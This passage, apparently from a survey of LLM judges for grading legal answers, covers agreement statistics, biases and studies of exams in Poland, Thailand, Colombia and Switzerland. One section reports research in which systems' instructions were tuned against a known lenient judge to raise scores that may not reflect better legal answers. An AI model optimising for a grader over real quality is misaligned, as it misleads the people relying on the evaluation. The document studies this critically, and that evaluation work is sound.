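This drop matters because benchmarks use judges to grade models' answers, not students'. But the evidence for it is thin, because there were only 15 model-written solutions. Each reviewer graded about nine of them, and a judge can hardly pass a significance test on so few. With 15 solutions, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.87, which includes 0.76. LEXam's judge passed on answers that were all model-written, but they were shorter, and some came from deliberately weak models, whose errors are easier to spot. So nobody yet knows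 whether judges grade strong, long model answers as well as they grade students' work. A study with 50 or more such answers could settle it.

The judge and the reviewers also disagreed more when a solution took a different route to its result than the reference solution did. A lawyer's own knowledge should help most in these cases.

### US attorneys and single criteria

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, tested LLM judges on a narrower task. Their benchmark has 413 open questions about US law, and practising attorneys wrote a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each, 9.4 on average. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations check out. Before using a judge, the researchers had three attorneys and three LLM judges give verdicts on the same 341 criteria, covering 45 answers to 15 of the questions.

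| Grader | Same verdict as the attorneys' majority | Cohen's kappa | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Attorneys, with each other | 83.4% | 0.644 | – | – |

Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three judges exceed the human baseline, but the judges and the baseline were measured differently. The judges' scores are their agreement with the majority of three attorneys, while the human baseline is the agreement between two individual attorneys. A majority is more reliable than a single attorney, because it is still correct when only one attorney makes a mistake.

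When three attorneys grade a pass-or-fail criterion, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs agrees. If pairs agree on 83.4% of the criteria, the attorneys must have been unanimous on about 75% and split on the rest. The average attorney then agreed with the majority on about 92% of the criteria, more than any of the LLM judges did.

That figure favours the attorneys in turn, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. A fourth attorney would be the fairest comparison. If attorneys make errors independently and equally often, she would match the majority about 89% of the time. So the judges are probably about as good as a typical attorney, or slightly worse, and not better. (One passage in the paper describes the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, in which case the judges really would be ahead. But the table's note calls it agreement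 between attorneys, and the table gives no error rates for them for that reason.)

The judges' errors also look larger when the judges are used to find failures. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of all criteria, but the attorneys had failed only 32.3% of them, so it passed about one in six of the criteria that the attorneys failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about one in eleven.

Drozdov and colleagues nevertheless chose GPT-5.4, because its pass rate of 66.3% was closer to the attorneys' 67.7% than Gemini's 61.0%. That makes sense for estimating how often a system is right, since GPT-5.4's wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel out. A firm that wants to decide whether to accept individual answers should probably prefer Gemini, which wrongly passes half as many.

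GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict as the majority of attorneys on 39 of the 45 whole answers (86.7%). The attorneys agreed with each other on 87.9%, with the same mismatch between the two standards.

In a second American study, *Law Professors Prefer AI over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US law professors rated short answers from language models and from their peers without knowing who had written them. As Manrique and colleagues summarise it, the professors preferred the models' answers, and a separate LLM judge reproduced the agreement among the experts. If professors often prefer a model's answer to a peer's, a reference answer by a single professor may be worse than the answer the judge is grading, and the judge may mark down the better answer for departing from the reference.

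### Colombian law and the level of the scores

The Colombian benchmark, published in October 2026, provides the clearest example of a judge that ranks systems much as lawyers do but misjudges how good they are. It has 1,042 questions from ten areas of law, and 15 models answered them without internet access. Besides the Ragas correctness score, Manrique and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-5.4, on 350 of the free-text questions. For each question, the judge split the reference answer into separate ideas and marked the essential ones. It then recorded which ideas each model's answer covered or contradicted, checked the cited provisions and graded the answer's legal adequacy from 1 to 5.

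To test this judge, a legal expert graded 323 of the same answers, and two students checked every cited provision. None of them knew which model had written an answer or what grade the judge had given.

| | LLM judge | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Average legal adequacy (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.85 |
| Answers useful to a practising lawyer | 8.8% | 41.8% |

The judge's ranking of the 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human team's. On individual answers, the weighted kappa was 0.635, and the judge's grade was within one point of the human team's 83% of the time.

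But the judge graded about half a point lower on average, and it missed roughly four in five of the answers that the humans found useful. Even if the humans agreed with every "useful" verdict the judge gave, kappa on that verdict could be at most 0.24. The small shift in grades probably had such a large effect because many answers were close to the cut-off between useful and not useful. The judge and the humans usually agreed at the extremes. When the judge gave a 1, the humans did too in 89% of cases, and when it gave a 5, they did in 90%.

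A firm using this judge to decide whether to buy legal AI would conclude that fewer than one answer in ten is useful, while its lawyers would say four in ten. Adding half a point to every grade would help, but the judge was stricter with some models than others. Its average grade ranged from 1.04 points below the human team's for one model to 0.36 points above for another. These differences are based on only about 21 answers per model, so some of the variation is chance.

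The ranking is also less impressive than the correlation of 0.88 suggests, because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ran from 58% to 91%, and that accuracy alone predicted their ranking on the Ragas correctness score with a correlation of 0.94. A developer who only wants to rank systems that differ this much may therefore not need an LLM judge.

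A single expert set the grades in the study, and nobody measured how closely a second expert would have agreed. Some of the judge's apparent strictness may therefore be due to this expert's leniency.

The judge did better at detecting bad citations. For answers that cited a provision, the judge and the human team agreed in 91% of cases on whether the answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement in this sample, the judge had missed a bad citation, so its errors all favored the models. This supports the benchmark's most worrying result, that only 53% of the 5,140 citations the judge checked were correct.

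Manrique and colleagues also tested the Ragas "answer relevancy" metric, for which a language model rates how directly an answer addresses the question. It needs no reference answer, so a firm could run it on every answer it sends out. Across all 11,055 answers, its rank correlation with the Ragas correctness score was 0.08, which is practically zero. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest average relevancy of the 15 models, at 0.82 against 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini's answers were clearly more correct.

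The correctness score is itself automatic and noisy, but noise can't explain a figure this low, because the two correctness judges correlated at 0.56 on single answers even though they work quite differently. A relevancy score can still identify an answer that ignores the question, but it doesn't measure whether the law is right, since a wrong answer about a New York deposit is as much on topic as a correct one.

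### When most answers get the same grade

When most answers get the same grade, kappa can be low even though two graders almost always agree, because chance alone would produce most of that agreement. Gwet's coefficient was designed for this situation. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail verdicts, where π is the average share of answers that the two graders pass, the formula is

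AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

When nearly every answer passes, the chance-agreement term 2π(1 − π) is close to 0, so AC1 is close to the observed agreement. A second version, AC2, gives partial credit when two grades are close on a scale with more than two grades.

The invented example below shows the strengths of each coefficient using two judges. One judge fails 80% of the answers that a lawyer would fail and 10% of the answers that the lawyer would pass, and the other judge passes every answer.

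| Test set | Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bad answers, 50 good | catches 80% of the bad ones | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 bad answers, 90 good | catches 80% of the bad ones | 89% | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 10 bad answers, 90 good | passes everything | 90% | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The careful judge makes errors at the same rate on both test sets, but its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.53 because the second set has fewer bad answers. Someone who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the judge had become worse. Gwet's coefficient is designed to avoid this problem, but it scores the judge that passes everything slightly above the careful one, even though a judge that passes everything is useless to a firm that wants to catch bad answers. Kappa underrates the careful judge but still ranks it above the one that passes everything.

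In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues at Bloomberg (2025) compared six LLM judges with human raters on how relevant search results were to lawyers' queries, using a four-point scale. GPT-4o agreed with the raters most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 and an AC2 of 0.78. They recommend AC2 for skewed grades, together with rank correlations.

Skewed grades probably explain only a small part of that difference. The study's Cohen's kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as complete disagreement, while AC2 gives the pair most of the credit for a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which can also give partial credit but doesn't adjust for skew, was 0.70. The study tested LLM judges on search results, not answers, and those models are now old.

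The paper's broader advice to use several measures is sound, because the choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Prometheus 2 8x7B beat LLaMA 2 70B on alpha (0.43 against 0.32) but lost on Spearman's rho (0.53 against 0.68). However, the paper's explanation of AC2 mistakenly puts the term 1 − Σp², where p is the share of answers with each grade, in the denominator. That denominator would shrink when grades are skewed, as kappa's does. In Gwet's formula, 1 − Σp² instead helps determine chance agreement.

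The Colombian citation check shows that a single coefficient is not enough to assess an LLM judge. Manrique and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.88 alongside the 91% agreement. These two figures imply that about 85% of the verdicts were the same, but they don't show whether that verdict was "bad citation" or "no bad citation". Cohen's kappa for these verdicts would be between 0.5 and 0.7. If most of the answers contained a bad citation, the judge caught about 90% of them, but if few did, it caught only about half. Both cases are consistent with the published agreement, the AC1 and the absence of false alarms, so a firm that wants to use such a judge needs the counts of correct passes, correct fails, false passes and false fails.

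## Known biases and errors of LLM judges on legal answers

An LLM judge's biases are systematic errors, which averaging over many answers does not remove. Researchers have tested most of these biases on general questions rather than legal ones. The two clearest legal examples come from exams in Poland and Thailand. The LLM judge on the Polish exam overlooked errors serious enough to disqualify a candidate, and almost all the LLM judges on the Thai exam missed a defensible reading of the grading rules.

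### Missed decisive errors

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the case from the 2025 exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must write a judgment on the case. The official examining committee graded the three models' judgments. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade them, with a prompt that contained the committee's criteria, the points for each and a twelve-point analysis of the correct solution.

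| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: committee / judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / judge | Bielik: committee / judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logic and wording of the ruling (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
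| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points and no "cardinal" error, one so serious that it disqualifies the judgment. All three judgments scored below 50 and contained a cardinal error. GPT-4o gave all three high marks and scored the worst within five points of the best. Its marks were close to the committee's only for language and for the structure of GPT-4.1's judgment.

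GPT-4o, the LLM judge, had the correct solution in its prompt. The main question in the case was whether an authority that rejected an incomplete bid should first have asked the bidder to complete it, as Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law requires. The judgment written by Bielik relied instead on Article 107(3), which restricts such additions. GPT-4o's evaluation described this serious error as a "minor discrepancy" and deducted only 2 of the 30 points for legal provisions. GPT-4o also missed a serious error in the judgment written by Claude. Its evaluation described the provisions as correctly referenced, although the committee found citations of articles that don't exist.

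Adding up the criteria would have hidden these errors even if the judge had graded the law correctly. If GPT-4o had given all three judgments 0 for legal provisions, as the committee did, their totals would still have been 60, 62 and 57. In a sum, an error can cost no more than the points for its criterion. To fail an otherwise perfect judgment, a single criterion would have to be worth more than 50 points, and none is worth more than 30. The official exam solves this with a second condition:

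pass = (total ≥ 50) and (no cardinal error)

The prompt that Karp and colleagues printed does not contain the second condition. A ten-point rubric for the New York deposit question has the same weakness. If the conclusion is worth two points, an answer can score 8 by getting the statute, the deadline, the forfeiture rule and the day count right, even if it wrongly concludes that the landlords may keep the money.

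Developers can fix this part of the problem by asking the judge to check separately for decisive errors, such as the wrong jurisdiction, a repealed statute or a reversed conclusion, and failing any answer that has one. The list of errors should be short because false alarms add up. If the judge wrongly reports each error in 3% of sound answers, independently of the others, a list of three errors fails about 9% of sound answers and a list of ten fails about 26%.

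The Polish study covers only three judgments and one judge, now an old model. The committee knew that language models had written the texts, although its members said that this did not influence them. A newer judge might well have recognised the errors, but it would still need the second condition, because the sum would hide an error even if the judge found it.

### Preference for the majority view

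*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council with 26 LLM judges. Each grader had the question, the official grading regulation and the official answer, and graded the same 15 essays on partnership and company law.

The examiners agreed well on 12 of the essays. The other three essays answered a question about when a company is bound by its directors' acts. They reached the correct result but did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, a good-faith exception that is decisive in the official answer. The regulation gives a correct result 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good, but only 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable. It has no rule for a correct result that omits the decisive section. The table shows the examiners' grades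 and those of three leading judges.

| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A decided that the missing section invalidated the reasoning, while examiners B and C gave credit for the substance of the good-faith argument. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings compatible with the regulation, but no judge applied examiner A's strict reading consistently. Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 points on these essays, in or near the range of B and C, and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near examiner A, with 1 and 0.5 points on two essays, but it gave the third 5.5.

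A New York lawyer might face the same choice with an answer that correctly tells the tenant the landlords forfeited the deposit but doesn't cite section 7-108. A firm that requires the citation would find nearly all of these judges too generous.

The usual ways of choosing a judge would not reveal this. On essay 1, the three leading judges gave 5.5 or 6, close to the examiners' average of 5.3, though no examiner gave either grade. The alternative annotator test favours such grades because it compares the judge and each examiner with the average of the other examiners. Without examiner A, that average is 7.5, and Claude's 5.5 is closer to it than A's 1. Without B, it is 4.5, and 5.5 is closer than B's 7. Without C, it is 4, and 5.5 is closer than C's 8. Claude therefore does better than all three examiners on this essay with a grade that matches neither reading of the rules. A judge that graded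 by A's reading would do better than B and C less often, so a developer who picks the judge closest to the panel would probably discard it.

GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller judge, made an error like GPT-4o's in Poland. It gave the three essays 7.5 or 8 points. Its explanations consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it put the essays in the "good reasoning" tier because the final result was correct.

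The finding about minority views rests on three essays, one question and a "majority" of two examiners. Examiner A was also somewhat stricter on the other 12 essays, averaging 5.5 points against 6.25 and 6.08 for the other examiners, so the disagreement partly reflects general severity. The uniformity of the 22 judges is harder to dismiss, because they include large and small models from many companies. A firm that wants the strict reading could write it into the rubric, for example by capping answers that omit the decisive provision at 1 point. The study did not test this, though the two low grades from GPT-5.4 Nano suggest that models can apply such a rule.

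### Length and formatting

Length bias is a preference for longer or shorter answers when the content is equally good. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured it on 50 pairs of answers to general questions. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The score is

length bias = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer − share in which it prefers the shorter one

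A second set of 50 pairs tested formatting, with the same content once as plain prose and once with headings, lists and bold type.

| Judge | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favoured longer answers. Claude's length bias of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so its preference for short answers could be chance. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. The formatting bias was larger than the length bias for every judge except Llama. Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, but four of the five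 judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

The newest judges react to length differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They changed one irrelevant feature of a pair of answers at a time and counted how often the judge changed its verdict. Judges sometimes change a verdict when they simply receive the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted that share:

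excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

The researchers called a result a bias only if they were confident that the excess was above 5 verdicts in 100. All five judges from 2026 were biased against padding added to the better answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the test, rewarded the padding.

None of the studies discussed here ran an experiment to isolate the effect of length on LLM judges' grades for legal answers. In the Colombian benchmark, longer answers tended to be rated more correct. That may reflect length bias, but a longer answer also has room for more correct law. To separate the two, a developer could pad some answers without adding any law, have a lawyer confirm that they are no better or worse, and check whether the judge's grades change. Because newer judges penalise padding, it is just as important to test whether they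 mistake useful content for padding. For example, "the landlord may still sue for unpaid rent" looks optional in an answer about a deposit, but a judge that treated it as filler would penalise the more careful answer.

### Position and self-preference

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position, usually the first, and it affects only judges that compare two answers. It has nearly vanished from current models. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 21 and 37 for the two 2024 judges.

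Soumik had already reported a negligible position bias of 0.04 or less for five models, including GPT-4o, which was also one of Lukassen's two older judges. Differences between the tests may explain the gap. Soumik showed the judge two identical answers and allowed a tie, whereas Lukassen and colleagues used answers of different quality and required the judge to pick a winner. A judge can call two identical answers a tie and still be influenced by order when it has to choose between two similar ones.

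A firm that switches to a cheaper judge may bring position bias back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing an explanation. A typical 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much as these models, but all eight had a position bias. Presenting the answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the bias and doubles the cost, which is still small.

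Self-preference means a judge favours answers from its own model or model family. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so a fair test compares its grades with human grades, both for its own answers and for other models' answers. The evidence is mixed. Soumik found that judges' preferences between model families varied and did not consistently favour their own family. In the Colombian benchmark, the GPT-5.4 judge was harsher on its own model.

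In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, graded the same answers to Swiss exam questions. Qwen3-32B had written some of the answers, and it scored them 5.2 points out of 100 higher than DeepSeek-V3 did. But it also scored answers from gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, 5.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 did, so the results don't show that it favored its own answers in particular. Neither judge is a neutral standard, and comparing them would miss any preference they share.

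### Labels, tone and citations

Judges also react to labels that say who wrote an answer or when. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, adding a one-sentence label to each text and then swapping the labels within each pair. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human expert and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time after the swap. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% after the swap. Gemini's choices moved less, from 58% to 42%.

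The judges had to give reasons, and none of their explanations mentioned a label. The explanations contained praise for clarity or completeness instead. A lawyer therefore can't tell from a judge's explanation whether a label affected the grade.

An answer's date can matter in law, since an answer from 1950 may apply a statute that has since changed, but a judge should then check the law rather than rely on the date label. A label that identifies an answer as a law professor's work isn't relevant in this way, so a developer comparing lawyers with language models should remove it. Removing labels doesn't solve the whole problem, because text inside an answer can also sway a judge.

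Tone also affected the judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues, including those from 2026, which often changed their verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The typical typed decision model identified the better answer in 99% of pairs before the rewriting, but in only 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Legal answers are rarely angry or cheerful, but a letter to a frightened tenant might be warmer than the reference answer.

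Invented citations are a more serious problem in law. Earlier studies found that judges favor answers that cite a source, even a fake one. Lukassen and colleagues found that the typed decision models were instead less likely to choose an answer with an invented citation. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer contained an invented book, link or quotation, and fell to 41% when the better answer did. The 2026 LLM judges also changed verdicts when the researchers added such a citation to the better answer. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so marking them down may be sensible. The researchers did not test real citations.

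Current judges may still miss invented legal authorities. A fake statutory reference such as "Article 514(4)" looks exactly like a real one, and the Polish and Colombian judges both accepted bad references. It is safer to look up each provision in a database of statutes and use the judge only to decide whether the provision supports the answer.

### Severity, repeated runs and new versions

LLM judges differ widely in severity, which is how high or low they grade overall. Fan and colleagues compared four judges on Swiss law exams and found that GPT-4o was the most generous, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter, and DeepSeek-R1 fell in between. The judges' grades differed most from the experts' on answers the experts disagreed about.

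Elganayni and colleagues show how much a developer can raise a system's scores by knowing which model will judge it. Each system started with the LEXam benchmark's standard instructions and revised them over six rounds. In each round, it read what went wrong in low-scoring answers, rewrote the instructions and kept the version with the best average score. The researchers ran this procedure once with the lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and once with the strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, then tested the new instructions on 2,541 other questions. The table shows the average scores out of 100 before tuning and after tuning with the lenient judge.

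| System | Strict judge, before | Lenient judge, before | Strict judge, after | Lenient judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 51.9 | 53.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 64.2 | 66.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 69.7 |

Before tuning, the lenient judge's scores were 1.3 to 6.4 points higher than the strict judge's, depending on the system, so no single correction would make the two judges comparable. After tuning, the top two systems swapped places in the strict judge's ranking, even though that judge was not used for tuning. The lenient judge scored the tuned Qwen3-32B above both larger models when they were untuned. A leaderboard that compares one developer's tuned system with another's untuned one therefore partly measures how much effort went into tuning the instructions.

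Tuning with the strict judge helped less, raising that judge's scores by 2.8 to 6.0 points. The strict judge mostly criticized unnecessary or wrong statements, and the resulting instructions were full of narrow prohibitions taken from individual questions. The lenient judge mostly criticized omissions, which led to general advice about how to structure an answer. That advice also worked for the strict judge.

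Higher scores might reflect better legal answers or only answers that better suit the judge. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All ten were longer than the originals, and the judges sometimes remarked on the wordiness but did not lower the scores for it. However, real improvement is most likely where the gains are largest, and no lawyers graded the old and new answers blind. The study therefore shows that developers can raise the scores, but not how much of the gain a client would notice.

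The same judge can also grade the same answer differently each time. In the Thai study, three judges graded the 15 essays three more times at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. Claude Opus 4.6 was effectively consistent. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the standard deviation of an essay's grade across runs averaged 0.39 points and reached 1.16 for one essay. With a pass mark of around 5 out of 10, variation of this size is enough to change whether a borderline essay passes. On pairs of general answers, the 2026 judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues changed between 1.8% and 9.3% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Grading each answer several times and averaging the results reduces this variation.

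New model versions bring larger shifts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 Pro gave the 15 essays an average of 6.2 points and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, gave them about 7.4. Claude Opus's average rose only from 5.9 to 6.3 between versions 4.6 and 4.7. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro between two tests of its legal assistant would have seen the average score rise by more than a point without any change in the assistant. Correlation would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.5 Pro correlated with examiner B better than any other judge did, at 0.83, while grading about a point higher than B. Developers should record the exact model version and regrade a fixed set of old answers whenever it changes.

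Some judges also use only part of the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 essays either 3.5 or 7.5 points, in effect a pass-or-fail verdict. Its written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem.

### What mitigation achieved

Soumik tested several ways of reducing bias in LLM judges on 400 pairs of chat answers with recorded human preferences. The most effective combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second call with the answers in reverse order, and declared a tie if the two calls disagreed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically significant.

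The best configuration still disagreed with people on 29% of the pairs. Removing position bias can't explain much of the gain, because there was almost none to begin with. Some of the gain may come from the tie rule, since the human preferences included ties and a method that declares more ties will match more of them. The original prompt also contained no criteria, and legal studies have found that adding good ones helps.

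Another approach is to have the judge collect evidence before it states a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this on summaries in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations from the source. It then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could no longer change, and finally ranked them. The researchers report that misleading labels affected the judge's rankings and explanations much less under this procedure. A legal version could require the judge to record the provision, deadline and conclusion in each answer before it is given a scoring scale, but none of these studies tested this on legal answers.

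LEXam counts only the lowest of three judges' scores, which made the result harder to raise by tuning. When Elganayni and colleagues tuned Qwen3-32B against the three judges together, the combined score rose only from 45.2 to 45.9. But the rule also lowers every score. The untuned answers that scored 45.2 under it averaged 55.8 with the strict judge alone. Adding another judge can lower the result but never raise it, so developers can't compare scores between panels of different sizes or read them as the share of correct answers.

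### Agreement among judges

High agreement among LLM judges does not always mean their grades are right, though developers sometimes treat it as evidence that they are. In the Thai study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three leading judges and 0.36 for the examiners (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Nearly all of the difference came from the three essays without the decisive section. On the other 12, alpha was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners. The judges looked more reliable mainly because none of them sided with examiner A.

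When the researchers removed the official answer from the prompt, the judges' agreement fell to an alpha of 0.47. This is still above the examiners' figure, though with only 15 essays these differences are uncertain. The judges' agreement did not depend on legal skill either. Eight of the judges had also sat the exam, and examiners had graded their answers blind. Grok 4.1 Fast scored only 8 out of 30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20, but as judges both sided with examiners B and C.

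Using several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each misjudge 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of answers. If they all misjudge the same answers, the majority is still wrong on 20%, even though the judges always agree. Lukassen and colleagues found that real judges are closer to the second case. The prompts that changed the typed decision models' verdicts were almost the same ones that affected the 2026 LLM judges, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups.

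Agreement among three LLM judges is therefore weaker evidence for a law firm than agreement among three lawyers with independent views. To find out how often the judges are all wrong about the same answer, the firm needs lawyers to grade a sample of the answers they judged. The sample should include questions on which lawyers might reasonably disagree.

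## What legal experts add as graders, and how far they agree

A lawyer grading an answer can look up the statute, while an LLM judge usually has only the texts in its prompt. Lawyers can therefore catch errors in sources, terms and reasoning that automatic scores handle poorly. But they also overlook things and disagree with each other, so their grades need testing too before anyone uses them to evaluate an automatic score.

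### Sources

A lawyer reviewing a citation checks whether the source exists, was in force at the relevant time and supports the statement. A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others. New York's fourteen-day deadline dates from 2019, so a real, accurately quoted decision from 2015 could mislead a tenant today. *Pickens v Lane* is real and recent, but an answer that cited it to show that a late landlord loses all his claims would state the opposite of what the court decided.

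Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, counted false citations in 189 essays by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. A law school graduate checked 2,575 references to statutes and 441 to precedents against the real law and found that about 15% of the statute references and 67% of the precedent references were false. The share of bad citations was probably higher, because the graduate looked for misquotations and references that did not match the real law, and could have missed real decisions cited for points they do not decide. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

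Seven law faculty experts also graded the essays from 0 to 100, looking at issues, analysis, application to the facts, structure and clarity. The table covers essays the models wrote without sample answers or statutes in the prompt.

| Model | Average grade | References to law | False references |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 681 | 236 (35%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 144 | 21 (15%) |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 103 | 12 (12%) |

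o3 invented the most law but got the best grades, possibly because it also cited far more real law than the other models. The experts mentioned invented sources in seven of their optional comments on o3's essays, while the graduate found 539 false references in the 63 essays o3 wrote across all prompts. The experts commented on only 104 of the 189 essays, so they may have noticed more than they wrote down. An expert's overall grade doesn't replace a citation check, so a developer who needs one should assign it as a separate task.

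### One wrong term

Suppose a woman sells her violin to a man whose cheque bounces, and she asks where she stands. A system answers:

> The buyer paid with a bad cheque, so his title to the violin is void. You may cancel the sale and demand the violin back.

The correct word is "voidable". Under section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which New York and nearly every other US state have adopted, a buyer with a voidable title can pass good title to someone who buys from him in good faith and for value. The section expressly covers a buyer whose cheque bounced. The woman can recover the violin while the man still has it, but once he sells it to a dealer who knows nothing about the cheque, the dealer owns it and she has only a claim for money against the man. A thief's title is void, so he can't pass ownership to anyone.

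A client who reads "void" may think she can take her time, while a lawyer who reads "voidable" would tell her to act at once. Whether the man who has the violin can make someone else its owner depends on which term is correct.

An answer that differs from the reference by only one word can have a token F1 of 0.96. An LLM judge may notice the difference, but the judge in LexFlip still gave more than six points out of ten to sentences with a single legally decisive edit.

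Steffes and colleagues had reviewers check terminology. A generated guiding principle failed on language if it misused an established legal term, because people outside the profession may use such terms interchangeably. Errors in legal reasoning had a separate category. Writing "void" for "voidable" belongs in both categories, and a developer who treated it only as a language error would underestimate its seriousness.

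### Right conclusions and wrong reasons

An answer to the deposit question might say that the landlords forfeited the money because they emailed their list instead of posting it. The conclusion is right, but the actual reason is that the list was late. The answer's reasoning would produce wrong advice for a tenant whose landlord emails a list after five days.

*A Two-Dimensional Evaluation Framework for Factual and Reasoning Assessment of LLMs* (Gultekin, Rossi Reich and colleagues, 2025) proposes independent scores for truthfulness and sound reasoning. It applies them to Italian asylum proceedings, where a decision depends on weighing evidence. In an invented example, one answer accurately reports the threats against an applicant but concludes that he is safe because he stayed in his village for another month. Another answer argues carefully from a country report that does not exist. A judge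 that gives one grade might score both 5 out of 10, even though a lawyer could repair the first by rewriting the argument, while the second needs new evidence.

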